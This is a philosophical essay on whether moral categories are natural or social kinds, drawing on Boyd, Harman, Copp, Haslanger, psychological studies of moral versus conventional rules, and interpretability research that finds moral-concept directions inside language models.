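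This answers Thomson's point, but good actions differ from tigers in another way. A tiger has most of the properties in its cluster, whereas a vaccination lacks properties such as having friends and enjoying music, and is good because of what it does for people who might have them. This is roughly how a diet is healthy because of what it does for the person who eats it. If all we know about two actions is that they are good, we can't infer much about what else they have in common.

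The category could still support predictions about the effects of good actions. If Boyd is right about clustering, a policy that meets one important need will tend to help meet others, including some its designers never considered. This would be a discovery, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

But harms cluster too. Poverty, illness, fear and violence often reinforce one another, and a secret police force can sustain fear and mistrust for decades. Clustering therefore can't be what makes the goods good. Boyd has to rely on his list of human needs to explain why they are good, and a critic may ask why morality should be about those needs. Boyd replies that we recognise moral language by its connection to them. We identify moral terms in a foreign language by their role in discussions of human goods and harms, and we don't treat a theological doctrine as a theory of moral goodness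 unless it addresses human well-being.

That is a plausible account of how translators identify moral terms, but it doesn't show that only human needs matter. Many people think a pig's suffering is bad, whatever its effect on human beings. Boyd could add animals' needs to the list, but then it would be harder to maintain that the goods support one another. Factory farming, for example, gives people cheap meat by frustrating most of pigs' needs.

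### What if there are several clusters?

Boyd thinks that if moral realism is false, the most likely reason is that human goods lack the unity it requires. There might be two or more stable ways of combining them, each neglecting some goods. For example, people in one society might live among relatives who look after them but watch everything they do, while people in another might choose their own work, homes and partners but often be lonely. Boyd considers the pessimistic possibility that human nature prevents any future society from securing all these goods together.

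Each community would then bring up its children to value what it could provide, and they would grow up needing those things more. Some of its moral beliefs would be true partly because people generally held them. Boyd accepts that this would refute moral realism as usually understood. "Good" would no longer stand for a single property, which he compares to what the philosopher Hartry Field calls partial denotation. Field thinks Newton's word "mass", for example, referred partly to each of two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes.

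Suppose people from the two societies argue about whether a young woman may leave her ailing parents to study abroad. Both sides might be right, each about the form of goodness that its own society sustains. But Boyd thinks that much of realism would survive, because the dependence of people's needs on their moral beliefs would still be causal. The elders of the close-knit society could be wrong in believing that their daughters were content, or wrong about which customs kept families together.

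*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) applies Boyd's point to an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street. Street holds that other communities' evaluative words could have stood for other properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is right. Boyd's point allows a reply that both communities could still be expressing mind-independent truths, since only which property a word picks out would depend on minds. But this doesn't help someone who understands both ways of life and has to decide where to bring up her children.

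Moral differences between societies don't always mean that there are several clusters. In an addendum to the 1988 paper, Boyd says that a cluster can vary across times and places and remain the same cluster, as a species can. Biologists can often check whether two populations interbreed. It is less clear what would show that two ways of life are forms of one moral cluster, but attempts to combine them would provide some evidence. If the close-knit society gave its young people more privacy and freedom, and relatives kept looking after one another for several generations, its old way of life would look less like a separate cluster and more like an incomplete version of a wider one.

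## Could moral categories be kinds sustained by human practice?

In Boyd's theory, a village's approval of its customs doesn't make them good, because what matters is how they affect people's needs. Other philosophers think morality depends on shared rules more directly, in something like the way money does. Put precisely, the thesis is that some moral terms pick out kinds that meet two conditions:

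1. The kind exists, and has the boundaries it has, because people share certain norms.
2. Its members have causes or effects in common that those norms don't stipulate.

Goodness, as Boyd defines it, fails the first condition because it depends on minds but not on anyone's norms about goodness. A category fails the second condition if its members share only what a rule requires of them, as in Khalidi's example of permanent residents who must be able to swim.

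The thesis is that human practice sustains the categories of theft and wrongness themselves, not only the norms about them. Nobody doubts that a village's habit of condemning theft is a fact about the village. Theft and wrongness should also be considered separately, because shared rules might settle which acts are thefts without settling whether theft is wrong.

### Agreements, needs and expectations

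Gilbert Harman, who doubted that moral facts explain our moral beliefs, also proposed that morality rests on tacit agreement, in a 1975 paper translated into Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). People have an agreement in his sense when each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. They need not have agreed at any particular moment, and the agreement lasts as long as they keep these intentions.

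Harman's main evidence is that most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. They think a doctor shouldn't cut up one patient to save five others with his organs, even though she ought to help as many patients as she can. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy alone. Harman explains it as the result of implicit bargaining. Rich and poor, strong and weak would all gain if everyone tried not to harm one another. But under a strict rule of mutual aid, the rich and strong would provide most of the help and get little back, so they would hold out for a weaker rule. This is plausible, though a sceptic could say that the very strong don't gain much from a ban on harm either, because they can defend themselves and might benefit from hurting others.

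Harman compares "wrong" to "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without any comparison. Similarly, he thinks an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another. He writes the moral "ought" as a relation with four places:

Ought(A, D, C, M)

This means roughly that, given considerations C and agent A's motivating attitudes M, D is the act A has the best reasons to do. Harman hypothesizes that M consists of intentions to keep an agreement.

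Harman limits this claim to what he calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought to have acted differently or that it was wrong of her to do what she did. Judgments that a person is evil or that an institution is unjust are not inner judgments. Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Inc., brought up to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, who is assigned to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that it would be wrong of this man to kill the manager, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and say that the killing would be terrible.

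David Copp bases morality on a society's needs, whereas Harman bases it on a society's agreements. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp says that a moral proposition such as "Torture is wrong" can be true, while the standard expressed by "Do not torture anyone!" is neither true nor false. The proposition is true if the corresponding standard has the right sort of status. In etiquette, a standard such as "Do not wear hats indoors!" may get its status from being customary. A moral standard has the right status if including it in the society's moral code would serve the society's needs and non-moral values better than the alternatives would. Copp originally asked which code the society would be rational to choose, but dropped the reference to choice after David Braybrooke suggested that the theory didn't need it.

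On Copp's view, wrongness is always relative to a society, as weight is relative to a gravitational field. But a society's members can be mistaken about what is wrong. They might firmly oppose birth control even though a code that permitted it would serve their society better. So wrongness depends on what a society is like and what it needs, but not on the norms its members follow.

Theories of social norms deal with the norms people follow. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm roughly as a rule that enough people prefer to follow if they expect most others to follow it and to think they ought to. Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, in *Explaining Norms* (2013), instead treat norms as clusters of attitudes, which members of a group know they share, about what people must do. Both books separate moral norms from other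 norms. Bicchieri thinks people's commitment to a moral norm doesn't depend on these expectations of others, and Brennan and his co-authors think people who hold a moral norm don't see it as resting on local practice. A norm can therefore exist because of people's attitudes even if those people believe it would bind them without those attitudes.

Of these philosophers, Copp comes closest to calling moral properties social kinds. He treats them as relations to a society, and UC Davis's profile, *David Copp*, describes them as natural properties. Harman's thesis is about the form of certain judgments, and only implies that one sort of wrongness is a relation to an agreement. Bicchieri and Brennan's group explain what norms are but leave open whether breaking one is really wrong. Whichever view is right, we need further evidence to show that wrong acts have effects in common.

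### Four test cases

Khalidi's two questions about social kinds show how differently moral categories can depend on people's attitudes.

| Case | Must people have thoughts about the kind? | Must people regard each instance as one? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise-breaking | Yes, about promises | No |
| Theft | Yes, about who may use what | No |
| Dishonour | Yes | Yes |
| Cruelty | No | No |

If Searle is right about promising, nobody can break a promise in a community without that practice. But a particular promise can be broken without anyone noticing. If I promise to water a neighbour's garden and forget, but it rains all week, I have broken my promise even if neither of us ever realises. People who find out about a broken promise usually become less willing to rely on the culprit or lend him money, and this effect is not part of any definition of a promise. Promise-breaking therefore seems to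 meet both conditions.

Some philosophers deny that the wrong of breaking a promise depends on the practice of promising. If a woman deliberately gets a stranger to rely on her help in crossing a river and then walks off, she seems to wrong him even if neither of them has ever heard of promising. On this view, the practice gives people an easy way to invite reliance, but it isn't what makes betraying that reliance wrong.

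Theft depends on rules about property, so a woman who carries home a deer from her neighbour's wood may be a thief in one society and an ordinary hunter in another. Theft can exist without a word for it, as long as people have rules about who may use what, and an undiscovered theft is still a theft. Where theft is common, we can expect people to spend more on guards and locks and to stop planting crops they can't protect. These effects aren't part of the property rules but partly depend on them, because hunters have less reason to guard a wood where everyone may take deer. So theft fits the thesis well, unless Locke was right that natural law creates property.

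Dishonour depends much more closely on attitudes. In a village that expects a man to answer insults, one who ignores an insult loses his standing only if his neighbours hold it against him. He would also lose it if they believed a false rumour that he had run from a fight. (Acting dishonourably is different, since a man can cheat at cards for years without anybody suspecting.) The neighbours' contempt is part of being dishonoured, so it doesn't count as an effect. But they might also start stealing his sheep because they no longer expect him to retaliate, and his sons might pick fights to restore the family's name. An anthropologist who found that such things regularly followed would have reason to think dishonour was a real kind in that village.

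Cruelty doesn't depend on norms. In Harman's example, the youths who set fire to a cat are being cruel even if nobody in their town has the concept of cruelty or objects to what they do. Cruelty does depend on minds, because the victim must be able to suffer and the tormentor must enjoy the suffering or not care about it. Khalidi's classification therefore puts it with racism. Some of its effects, such as the victim's fear of the tormentor, also occur whether or not anyone disapproves. Cruelty may well be a real kind, but it fails the first condition, and shared norms could at most explain why it is wrong.

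It is harder to see what wrong acts in general have in common. In a community that condemns broken promises, theft and cruelty, people who do any of these things can expect blame and may try to hide what they did. But people who marry foreigners can expect the same in a community that condemns such marriages. People's belief that an act is wrong predicts blame, which was Harman's point about the burning cat. On Copp's account, a society can be mistaken about which acts are wrong, so wrongness doesn't reliably predict blame. His account does guarantee that a society would serve its needs better by adopting the justified code, but this is true by definition. Researchers could still test whether societies with unjustified codes also tend to be less stable or to lose more members to emigration.

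### Do people treat moral rules as conventions?

If wrongness depends on shared norms, one might expect people to think that changing the norms could make a wrong act right. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether people think this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his method. An experimenter tells a child about someone who pushes a schoolmate off a swing, or who wears pyjamas to school. She asks whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it or the principal allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another town or country. She also asks the child to give reasons for the answers.

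By the age of four, most children say that pushing would be wrong whatever the principal said and wherever it happened, because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the principal allowed it. Researchers have found the same pattern in several countries and religions, and among children with autism.

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues noticed that almost all the harmful acts in these studies were things children do in a playground, even in a study of imprisoned murderers with psychopathy. They recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each one two versions of a scenario, asking whether the act was OK and how bad it was on a scale from 0 to 9. In six of the nine sets of scenarios, the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act. The table gives the percentage of participants who said the act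 was OK.

| Act | If not prohibited | If prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Two other sets varied the time or place. Many participants thought it was OK for a ship's officer to give a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago, but not in 2004. In the other set, 11% said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7% for the American South. This difference is small, although Kelly and colleagues call it dramatic, and about nine in ten participants rejected slavery in each place.

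The differences in the table are large enough to show that many adults think the wrongness of some harmful acts depends on authority. They don't show that people treat rules against harm as mere conventions, since in four of the six cases most participants said the act wasn't OK even when no authority had prohibited it. The prohibition also adds a second offence, because a sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is disobeying his superiors too. Participants in the commando scenario were also told that most people in the military thought the abuse was useful preparation. They may have taken official approval as evidence that the harm served a purpose, without thinking that the approval justified it.

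Later work hasn't settled the dispute. In 2015 Daniel Fessler and colleagues asked people in seven societies about serious offences such as rape and wife-beating, and many responses again departed from Turiel's pattern. Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza criticised the argument of the 2007 study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether moral judgments form a single psychological kind with the features Turiel described.

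Other researchers have found people who judge apparently harmless acts the way Turiel's children judged pushing. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Their other answers suggested that they considered this a moral wrong. Turiel replied that they believed the son's acts would keep his father's soul from receiving salvation, and so saw them as harmful. To avoid this problem, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants directly whether acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag harmed anyone. Many participants saw no harm in some of these acts but still thought they would be wrong whatever the authorities said. If this result holds up, a culture can teach its members to see some rules as more than conventions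 even when those rules don't prevent harm.

None of these experiments directly tests whether wrongness depends on practice. Turiel's questions mostly concern what one authority could change, and many things that depend on practice are beyond any one authority's control. A teacher can't make bottle tops legal tender, or make "dog" the English word for cats, by announcing it. A child who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it could therefore be right whether or not wrongness depends on practice. The questions about other countries and centuries come closer to testing this, but people can be mistaken about what their institutions depend on, as Thomasson's community was when it thought God had appointed its king.

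### A society that approves of cruelty

The main objection to basing wrongness on shared norms is that it seems to count some wrong acts as right. Suppose the people of a city burn prisoners alive for entertainment, and everyone there approves. If shared norms determine what is wrong, the burnings are apparently not wrong. Most people would reject the theory rather than accept this.

Harman accepts part of it. He describes a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery, and nothing else in their moral understanding counts against it. In his view, we can say that this society is unjust and that slavery shouldn't exist there, but we can't properly say that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman 1978) defends the principle behind this, which is that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because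 she is ignorant of the facts, hasn't thought something through, or has a defect such as irrationality.

Harman illustrates this with Richard Brandt's account of Hopi morality. It seemed to Harman that a typical middle-class American was subject to a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly, while a typical Hopi didn't accept such a strong demand and wasn't ignorant or irrational in rejecting it. If so, the demand didn't apply to the Hopi.

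On Harman's view, we can condemn the burnings but cannot say that the people who light the fires ought to stop. This is a serious drawback, because people regularly say that slave owners acted wrongly without checking whether the owners' own principles gave them a reason to free anyone, and it is hard to believe that these speakers are all misusing the word.

Copp can say more, because on his view the city's approval doesn't justify its code. If any citizen might be the next prisoner, the city would probably serve its needs better by banning the burnings. But suppose the victims are always foreigners, and the spectacle frightens off enemies who would otherwise invade. A code that permitted the burnings might then serve the city's needs best. Copp finds it plausible that everyone has an obligation not to torture, at least in most circumstances, but he treats it as an empirical question whether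 the same rules would best serve every society.

Epstein's account of anchoring suggests a different reply. We can apply a kind to societies that lack the facts that anchor it, as we do when we call Genghis Khan a war criminal and as anthropologists do with *caste* and *serf*. Suppose that our norms anchor the kind *wrong act*, and that hurting people for fun is sufficient for an act to belong to it. The burnings meet this condition. The citizens' approval makes no difference, because approval isn't part of the condition. If our descendants came to enjoy such spectacles, they would be acting wrongly too. Different norms would have anchored a different kind, but they wouldn't have made cruelty right in our current sense of the word.

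The reply works only where local opinion doesn't help determine whether the category applies. It works for cruelty but not for dishonour, since a man's standing in his village depends on what people there think of him. Theft is in between. We can ask whether a society with no word for theft had thieves, but to find out who they were, we need to know that society's rules about property.

With this reply, someone who thinks that moral kinds depend on practice can consistently say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. She can apply that judgment to the torturers as well as to their city. She can also allow that a whole society is mistaken about which of its acts are wrong in her sense.

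But the people of the city can argue the same way. Their norms might anchor a kind of their own, *wrong\**, which includes sparing a prisoner whom the crowd has come to see burn. When we spare prisoners, we act wrongly\*, however much we approve of mercy. Each side can then describe the other's conduct truly in its own terms. Similarly, when two towns set different weight limits for little dogs, nobody thinks that either is mistaken about what a little dog is. Yet we and the people of the city seem to disagree about what to do with the prisoners. Harman thinks that when two relativists discover that they are judging by different moralities, they have to stop saying simply that the act is or isn't wrong, which would end the argument without settling what happens to the prisoners.

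The reply doesn't explain why our anchors should have authority over theirs. David Velleman remarks in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that nobody has shown any one set of moral norms to be universally valid. We can't settle the matter by appealing to our own norms, which forbid the burnings, because the city's norms forbid mercy. Copp holds that a moral code has authority because it enables people to live together and meet their needs, and that looking for anything more is a mistake. This may explain why the citizens should follow a good code among themselves, but it doesn't explain why they should care about foreigners whose deaths keep the city safe.

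A defender of the anchoring reply might say that our norms are better because they protect people from agony. This is a good reason to prefer them, but it suggests that the burnings are wrong because of the agony rather than because of our practice of condemning them. She could add that we count agony as a reason only because our norms tell us to. But then the citizens can say the same about their pleasure in the spectacle, and she again has no reason to call our norms better.

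## Can norms sustained by a practice be used to criticise that practice?

Suppose a woman grows up in the city where everyone enjoys watching prisoners burn, and begins to have doubts. If the city's practices settle what is right there, she has no local norm to appeal to. If she appeals to norms from elsewhere, her neighbours can ask why those norms should apply to them. Critics of ordinary institutions face a milder form of this problem, which Haslanger calls the critical dilemma in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (2020). They risk paternalism if they bring in outside values, but if they rely on local values, they may not be able to see what is wrong with those values.

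Haslanger quotes a passage from Adam Smith that illustrates the second danger. Smith counted something as a necessity if custom made it shameful to go without it. By this test, leather shoes were a necessity for the poorest men and women in England, but only for the men in Scotland, where poor women could go barefoot without disgrace. A critic who asked only whether Scottish women had what custom required would have found nothing to criticise.

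### Holding an institution to its word

The simplest way to criticise a practice by its own norms is to point out that people aren't doing what they say they do. If a hospital announces that it treats patients in order of medical need but lets donors jump the queue, a patient can complain without any theory of justice, by comparing the appointment book with the hospital's own rule.

Criticising a practice by its own declared norm is harder when people disagree about what the norm requires. In 2013 Calliope Wong, a trans woman, applied to Smith College, a women's college in Massachusetts. Richardson (2023), in *Exclusion and Erasure*, recounts that the college returned her application because undergraduate applicants had to be "female at the time of admission". Wong went public, and many students, alumni, parents and staff supported her. After a year-long process, Smith changed its policy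 to admit trans women.

The criticism from within is that Smith said it educated women but was turning a woman away. This persuades only people who already think that trans women are women, which the admissions policy denied. Smith could also have removed the inconsistency by declaring a narrower purpose. Richardson considers a similar defence, that the college was using "woman" in a special sense for admissions and wasn't denying that Wong was a woman. He replies that using the word this way further marginalises trans women, whatever the college intends. This objection is based on harm, and it would apply even if Smith had never declared any purpose.

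If a society's laws openly rank people by birth, and its officials apply those laws exactly as written, then its practice follows its norms. Anyone who wants to criticise the practice has to judge the norms themselves.

### Criticising the conditions for membership

Wong's complaint was about who could be a Smith student. Richardson calls her case one of exclusion, in which the membership conditions of a socially constructed group unjustly rule someone out. He contrasts it with an imaginary college that formally admits trans women but is so hostile that they stop applying. Wong's supporters had to change a rule, while critics of the imaginary college would have to change how people behave there.

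People can also suffer an injustice by being members of a kind. Richardson cites Jenkins's example of marriage in England and Wales before 1991, when wives weren't entitled to refuse sex with their husbands. Letting more people marry wouldn't have corrected that injustice, so critics had to change what being a wife involved.

Erasure, in Richardson's sense, occurs when a person's social identity unjustly makes it indeterminate whether she can belong to a group. His example is Bryn Mawr, another women's college, in 2007. Its policy clearly admitted women who weren't trans, excluded men who weren't trans, and let students stay if they became men after enrolling. But it didn't make clear whether trans applicants were eligible. A task force then announced that the college admitted only female students and would consider unclear cases individually, which left the question open.

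Richardson compares such policies to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a law that bans vehicles from a park. The law clearly bans cars, but its drafters may never have thought about roller skates. Similarly, people who write admissions rules may never have thought about trans applicants.

Richardson thinks erasure can be more dangerous than exclusion because it gives critics less to attack. Smith's refusal was definite enough to start a campaign, while an applicant to Bryn Mawr could learn only that the college would look into her circumstances. This is plausible, but silence doesn't always hide an injustice. Bryn Mawr set up its task force because people had noticed the gap, and Richardson accepts that absences can be conspicuous. An applicant might also prefer an uncertain chance to a certain refusal, and critics who demand a clear rule may get one that excludes her.

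### Judging an institution by its function

Opponents of same-sex marriage have often argued that it would replace marriage with a different institution. In *Understanding Institutions* (2016), Guala replies by distinguishing types of institution from tokens. As he and Hindriks later summarised the distinction in *Institutions and Functions* (2020), a type is defined by the coordination problems it solves, and a token is one particular solution to them.

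According to Guala, marriage regulates the behaviour of people who pool their resources to bring up children, manage property and help one another. Rules about who may marry belong to particular tokens of marriage, so a society can change them and still have marriage. Two women who own a house and are bringing up a child face much the same problems as a married couple. If a contract between them solves those problems in much the same way, it is a marriage, even if no earlier law allowed it.

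Guala offers an alternative to Haslanger's ameliorative approach. He takes her to hold that what an institution is depends on the rules people should follow, and he thinks this view is incompatible with realism. On his view, reformers can change the rules of marriage, but their aims don't determine what marriage is.

So far the argument shows only that same-sex unions can be marriages. To conclude that a society ought to allow them, a critic has to add that the current rules deny some couples a benefit without helping marriage serve its function for anyone else. This is a good argument against anyone who values the function marriage has in Guala's account. A traditionalist might answer that marriage's real function is to tie parents to their biological children, but would then have to explain why couples too old to have children may marry.

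It's also doubtful that functions define institutions. *Institutional Genidentity* accepts that institutions solve problems of cooperation and coordination, but denies that this function defines them, because an institution can remain the same institution while what it does changes. Hauswald's *Institution Types and Institution Tokens* questions Guala's comparison between classifying institutions and classifying organisms, and proposes a different way to combine realism about marriage with reform. Even if both papers are right, critics can still ask how well the present rules serve the people who live under them.

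Bad functions are a more serious problem. *Not for Anything*, an essay in the literary magazine The Point, argues that the existing function of marriage has no obvious moral significance and that people are free to change it. Guala himself mentions a rule that husbands give orders and wives follow them, and warns that such arrangements aren't necessarily good. The rule solves a coordination problem, since the couple never has to argue about who decides. A critic who objects to it must think something matters more than avoiding arguments, and she can't learn what that is by studying how well the rule works.

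### Taking away the appeal to nature

People often defend a hierarchy by saying that it is natural. Critics debunk this defence by showing that a supposedly natural category is social. Klassen (2016), in *Social Constructionism and the Possibility of Emancipation*, describes the aim as making room for criticism by showing that the category isn't inevitable. Cooper (2023), in *Social Kind*, explains that people can demand a justification for the advantages and disadvantages of belonging to a category if these are contingent and alterable.

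Cooper discusses an example from Ásta in which voting always takes place on the second floor of a building with no lift. An official who saw only the attendance records might conclude that people in wheelchairs have little interest in politics. The stairs explain the records better, and they are something the town could change.

Cooper thinks a critic who says that a category is social by definition must also explain why it looked natural. She suggests that people jointly act on ideas about what its members are properly like, and so make those ideas look true, as in Mill's example of girls and boys. A critic who can explain the regularities this way also removes the main evidence for calling the hierarchy natural.

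Showing that a norm has a social origin doesn't refute it, though. The rule that people in France drive on the right is entirely social, and nobody objects to it for that reason. A natural origin doesn't justify leaving something as it is either, since short sight is natural and we correct it. Someone who can no longer claim that nature made women unfit to govern may argue instead that families do better when women stay at home. The critic then has to answer that argument on its merits.

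Exposing a false belief has similar limits. Tommie Shelby uses "ideology" to mean widely held ideas that misrepresent society and so help to keep it unjust. Haslanger finds two sources of criticism in this account, the misrepresentation and the injustice. According to Magaña (2025), a growing number of philosophers want to rely on flaws in people's beliefs and avoid moral premises. But if villagers keep their well clean because they think a spirit lives in it, proving that there is no spirit gives them no reason to start throwing rubbish down the well. To know whether a practice should end along with the false belief that supports it, we need to know what else can be said for and against the practice.

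### Starting from a complaint

Haslanger doesn't think critics need a theory of justice before they begin. We know slavery is wrong without one, and philosophers test their theories against such judgments. She is interested in consciousness raising, in which people compare their experiences and come to see their social position differently. It often starts with what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls a "gut refusal" to be subordinate.

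A refusal by itself doesn't give anyone else a reason to act. A child who hates going to bed hasn't given his parents a reason to change his bedtime. Haslanger describes how people can turn a refusal into a claim on others. Someone who feels mistreated tells others in her position, and together they ask whether she is overreacting, whether she has met one unpleasant person, or whether people treat all of them this way. If one man can't take people in baseball caps seriously because of a personal association, he is biased, but there is no social practice to reform.

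When the problem is more general, the group looks for its cause and tests its explanation against the evidence, including social science. Its members can then claim that the practice is unjust. Haslanger calls this a pro tanto claim, meaning that it counts in favour of change but other claims may outweigh it.

One of her cases is from Bethesda-Chevy Chase High School, where girls learned in 2019 that boys had made a list rating their looks, with scores from 5.5 to 9.4, given to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls went to the main office to protest that this was inadequate, and the school then held a two-and-a-half-hour discussion in which several girls described being harassed or abused. The boy responsible for the list said afterwards that making it hadn't seemed so terrible in a culture where such talk was normal.

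The boys' norms gave the girls little to appeal to, but the girls had also learned from #MeToo, a movement in which women spoke publicly about sexual harassment and abuse. Haslanger points out that everyone moves between several social worlds, such as home, work and religious life, and may notice in one that another could be different. So people can use norms sustained by one practice to criticise another. Even in the city that burns prisoners, the woman with doubts might be a nurse who has learned to relieve pain. Her training gives her a standard for judging the burnings, though it doesn't prove that her neighbours should accept it.

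Haslanger notes that neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination also have grievances and come to see society differently, which poses a difficulty for her own account. She answers that their demands rest on false claims, so nobody has to honour them, even if no evidence would persuade the people who make them. Stevenson (2023) objects that a group with false background assumptions may conduct research that seems to confirm its prejudices. Drawing on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, Stevenson proposes that groups defer to diverse, properly regulated scientific communities, which would help with claims about vaccines.

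But some bad complaints contain no factual mistakes. Suppose the nobles of a newly democratic country compare experiences and discover that commoners have stopped bowing to them. The change is widespread, it affects them because of their social position, and they are right about its cause. Most of us would still say they have lost nothing they were entitled to, and that is a moral judgment that a survey could not establish.

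Haslanger accepts that some disagreements may be irreducibly moral. She holds that there are moral truths, such as that the Atlantic slave trade was wrong, but leaves open what makes them true. In a later lecture, Haslanger (2023) argues that social values can be products of history and still be objective. Her method is most convincing when it uses clear wrongs to identify ones that custom hides, for instance by asking how far some wage labour resembles slavery. It is less useful to someone who disputes the clear cases.

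### When everyone agrees and nothing changes

A criticism can be correct and widely accepted without having any effect. The philosopher Kirun Sankaran argues that many harmful practices are conventions that anyone would be worse off abandoning alone. *Ideology Critique and Game Theory* (Barrett 2023) quotes him as saying that even if every member of a community came to see its norms about women's chastity as unjust, there would be no guarantee that they would adopt better ones.

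Foot-binding in China shows how this could happen. Suppose the table gives a family's payoffs, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers.

| | Other families bind | Other families don't bind |
|---|---|---|
| This family binds | 1 | 2 |
| This family doesn't bind | 0 | 3 |

Every family would most like foot-binding to end. But as long as other families bind their daughters' feet, a family that stops gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1, because its daughter may never find a husband. Parents need to know that other families will stop too, and public pledges can give them that assurance. Telling them that binding is cruel doesn't help, since they already want it to stop. The political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the rate of foot-binding was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. We would expect such a rapid collapse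 if many families had been waiting for one another.

Barrett replies that Sankaran underestimates how far criticism can change the way people rank the outcomes and which outcomes they think are possible. Parents who believe that binding is harmless, or that it is natural and can't be changed, don't have the preferences in the table. They may want to bind regardless of what their neighbours do. Once critics correct these beliefs, the parents face a coordination problem, which pledges can solve.

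Buchanan (2024) similarly argues in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology* that, in caste and sexist systems, someone who thinks she is naturally inferior won't get as far as weighing the risks of resistance. He adds that moral conviction can lead people to act even without assurance that others will join them.

Persuading a few people can also be enough to start a wider change. Barrett imagines that some women will take paid work once 30% of other women do, others once 31% do, and so on. If critics persuade enough women to reach 30%, each group that joins may lead the next to follow, without anyone organising it.

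Sankaran's argument depends on the practices being equilibria, but Haslanger denies in *Agency within Structures and Warranted Resistance* (2020) that all conventions are conventions in Lewis's sense. Still, Sankaran is right that reformers should find out why people conform. The philosopher Joseph Heath suggests that if nearly everyone seems to accept a criticism and nothing changes, the obstacle is probably a collective action problem. Barrett thinks this pattern is good but inconclusive evidence of such a problem, because attitudes may be shifting unseen towards a tipping point. Neither possibility affects whether the criticism is justified. Haslanger treats that question separately from whether the criticism will persuade people and what they should do about it.

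### Does a critic have to be a realist?

Haslanger thinks critics should be realists about social kinds. She argues that if everything were socially constructed, saying that gender is would be much less significant. Cooper disagrees, because even someone who thinks human agreement determines the boundaries between chemical elements can say that gold's melting point depends on its atoms, while the gap between men's and women's earnings depends on how people treat one another. For Cooper, the crucial point is that women's intrinsic properties don't explain the gap, and an anti-realist can accept that.

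Cooper is right, but her anti-realist explains the regularities among women by how people treat them, and so already accepts most of what it takes to call women a real kind. The anti-realist can still deny that the kind has a boundary independent of how we classify people. Critics of a practice rarely need to settle that question, but they do need to know about causes. For example, before a town spends money on moving its polling station downstairs, it should find out whether the stairs were keeping anyone away.

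Some criticisms don't need a projectible category. Wong could object to Smith's rule even if the applicants it excluded had nothing else in common. Haslanger suggests that injustice may not be a proper kind, in which case a theory of what all injustices share could lead people to overlook the ones that don't fit. If so, we can know that foot-binding and a whites-only college are both unjust without expecting them to have much else in common.

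## What have language models learned when they represent moral concepts?

People describe many injustices in the same words, whether or not those injustices have much in common, and language models learn from what people write. A language model is a network of simple computing units that learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Nobody gives it a definition of cruelty, yet researchers have found patterns inside these networks that correspond fairly well to moral concepts. It is harder to say whether the patterns track something independent of human minds, a social kind, or only the way people talk.

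### How to find a concept in a network

As a model processes a passage, each of its layers represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To look for a concept such as harm, researchers run many sentences about harm through the model, along with comparable sentences about other things, and subtract one average from the other:

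direction of harm = average activations for harm − average activations for the rest

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the harm sentences average (3, 1) and the rest average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number separates the two sets. A new sentence at (2.5, 4) scores high for harm, and one at (0.5, 4) scores low. Some researchers instead train a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns which weighted sum of the numbers best separates the two sets of sentences.

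A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might never use it. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs (steering) or remove the direction from them (ablation). If the model's answers change as expected, the direction helps to produce them.

### Five moral concerns

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to 14 open models from four families. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they assembled about 200 short scenarios by expanding an existing set with a language model and having people check the results. They added breaches of social convention as a control, following Turiel's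 distinction between morality and convention.

Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, giving the models only the text. In all seven base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, each of the five directions set apart the posts with the matching label. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the scores overlapped a good deal, even though Yu and colleagues reported the layer where each direction worked best. They call the models' moral concepts "isomorphic to human judgment", which is too strong a description of these results.

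The steering results are more impressive. Adding a direction raised a model's score on the matching part of a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The effect was close to linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Yu and colleagues also broke the directions down into narrower features in some models. In one Llama model, the care direction divided into features for physical suffering and features for emotional distress.

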